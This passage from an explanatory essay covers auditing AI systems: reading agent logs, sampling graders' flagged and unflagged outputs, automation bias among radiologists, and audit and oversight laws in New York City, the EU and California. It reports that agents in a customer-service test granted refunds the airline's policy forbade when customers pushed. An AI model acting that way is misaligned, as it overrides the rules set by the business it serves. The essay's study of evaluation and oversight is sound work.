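To check the search, people read samples of flagged logs for three of the criteria. They agreed with 87% of the 49 flags for one criterion, 94% of the 36 for another and all 31 for the third. They did not measure how many problems the search missed, because finding a miss in such long logs is much harder than confirming a flag. The search could therefore have done equally well on this check while missing most of the bad behaviour.

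In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend checking a balanced sample of logs from each category, including some that the software marked as clean. For rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, they advise setting up the search to miss as few cases as possible. This will produce more false alarms, but people can easily discard them.

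They also used log reading to check the airline version of the same customer-service test. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models judged whether the recorded answers were right without seeing the official grade, and people then checked each task. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

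The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks because agents fail them would raise the average even if the tasks were sound, so the human check, not the higher average, justifies removing these.

Reading the logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In tasks where the simulated customer pushed for a refund or other benefit that the airline's policy did not allow, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

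One objection to using a language model to read logs is that someone then has to check the model's work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specified behaviour is much easier than completing a long task. That is plausible, and they do not claim that log reading is sufficient. Someone still has to specify which behaviours the model should look for.

Reading logs also does not guarantee that the scoring code is correct. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified four scoring errors from public records, without running any agents. Three were on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them and added disclosures within five weeks. Even a correct change to scoring code can make old and new results incomparable. On another test, rescoring moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

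### Reading cases before automating

Some practitioners advise reading cases before deciding what software should count. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), a guide for developers of AI products, recommends that a person first read and annotate 30 to 50 records of a system's behaviour. A language model can then group the notes into categories and apply them to more cases, but people should review the groups and check the labels used to test any model that grades outputs.

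The guide gives the example of users complaining about "lag". If a language model files these complaints under "performance issues", the developer may not notice that slow responses are a recurring problem. Similarly, a category called "login issues" could combine crashes with slow logins, which need different fixes.

This advice comes from experience rather than an experiment. Fifty random cases give a 95% chance of seeing a particular failure only if it affects about 6% of cases or more. To find rarer failures, people need to read more cases or have some way of choosing which ones to read.

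### Dividing 500 reads

Suppose a model grader flags 2,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers as failures, and people have time to read 500 answers. If they read only flagged answers and find that 60% are real failures, they can estimate that about 1,200 of the flags are correct. But they can't tell whether the grader missed another 100 failures or another 5,000, because they haven't read any of the answers it didn't flag.

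To learn about failures the audit missed, people have to read some of the 98,000 unflagged answers. The table shows what different ways of dividing the 500 reads would achieve if the unflagged answers were picked at random and none turned out to be a failure.

| Flagged answers read | Unflagged answers read | Real failures confirmed, on average | Margin of error for the share of correct flags | Missed failures still plausible |
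|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 300 | ±4.3 points | No useful limit |
| 400 | 100 | 240 | ±4.8 points | Up to 2,900 |
| 250 | 250 | 150 | ±6.1 points | Up to 1,170 |
| 100 | 400 | 60 | ±9.6 points | Up to 730 |

If reviewers read 100 unflagged answers and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged answers could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. That would be about 2,900 failures among the 98,000 unflagged answers, more than twice the number of real failures the grader flagged, so the grader would have caught only 29% of all failures. If the reviewers read 250 and found no failures, they could say that the grader had probably caught at least half.

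The best way to divide the reading between flagged and unflagged answers depends on its purpose. If each confirmed failure lets someone correct a harmful decision, moving 100 reads to unflagged answers means about 60 fewer corrections. If the aim is to decide whether to trust the grader, the move is worthwhile, because it barely affects the estimate for the flagged answers and provides the only information about failures the grader missed. Readers may also notice a kind of failure that the grader wasn't set up to find.

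One failure among the 100 would suggest that the grader missed roughly 980, though the true number could be much lower or higher. The reviewers should then read more unflagged answers before relying on the grader.

A subgroup audit needs more reads because each group needs its own sample. Limiting the plausible miss rate to 3% takes 100 reads per group with no misses found, so 500 reads could cover only five groups.

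### Deferring to the software

These calculations assume that people judge each case independently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with 27 radiologists, who assigned breast scans to standard categories of cancer suspicion. Each scan came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced chose it 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

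The radiologists were diagnosing patients, not checking an audit, but a reviewer who knows that software has flagged a case is in a similar position. The people who checked the agent logs read only flagged runs, so they knew the software's verdict, and some of their high agreement with it may reflect deference to the software.

People don't always follow an algorithm's ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring in which employers shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking between 18% and 31% of the time when there were fewer applications. When a job draws thousands of applications, recruiters may never open the files of applicants the software rejects, so they can't disagree with its decisions.

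An auditor can reduce reviewers' deference to the software by mixing flagged and unflagged cases and hiding which are which. This works better when the mix is fairly even. If 400 of the 500 cases are flagged, reviewers will soon learn to expect a failure. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they see the software's answer also helps keep their judgment independent.

### What the law requires

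The New York City, European Union and California laws discussed here do not let a statistical audit replace any human review they require. Some of them do not require human review.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to treating an audit as enough. It requires the yearly bias audit described earlier and makes employers publish a summary of the results. The law doesn't require anyone to read applications or the tool's outputs, and it sets no minimum ratio for the tool. A ratio pooled over many jobs can also hide adverse impact in some of them, as the pymetrics data showed.

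Human involvement can remove the legal requirement for an audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may therefore fall outside the law, even if they read the applications carelessly.

Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search 391 employers' websites. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer may use no covered tool or may have decided its tool is not covered. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

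The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

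The EU's AI Act treats bias checks and human oversight as separate duties for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee, override or stop it while it is in use. It also mentions the risk that people will rely too much on the system's output.

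A system that passes a bias check under Article 10 still needs human oversight under Article 14. But Article 14 does not generally require people to read every output or a random sample. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

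California has begun to regulate AI auditors without making audits compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) list both as passed. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits from that date. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which is much broader than a comparison of results between groups.

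SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that assess AI systems, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1. The software trade group BSA, which opposed the bill, noted that amendments in August made clear that developers and deployers don't have to undergo an audit.

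Another California bill, SB 947, would require human judgment directly. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes how it would bar employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an automated system's output. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would need a person to corroborate the output, even if the system had passed a bias audit. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September 2026.

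US medical regulation allows more use of statistical testing in place of studies with human users. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, describe how the FDA assesses AI that analyses medical images. In standalone testing, a program compares the device's results with reference answers, and the test data should include enough patients from each relevant subgroup to analyse that subgroup separately. If a clinician has to interpret the device's output, the FDA generally also requires a reader study, which measures how well clinicians perform with the device.

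Petrick and colleagues, who work at the FDA, say that standalone results can provide a benchmark that reduces the need for clinical testing in later applications. Even then, the device's accuracy on its own is usually not enough if its benefit depends on how a clinician responds. A reader study can reveal that doctors follow the device's mistakes, which comparing its outputs with reference answers would not show.
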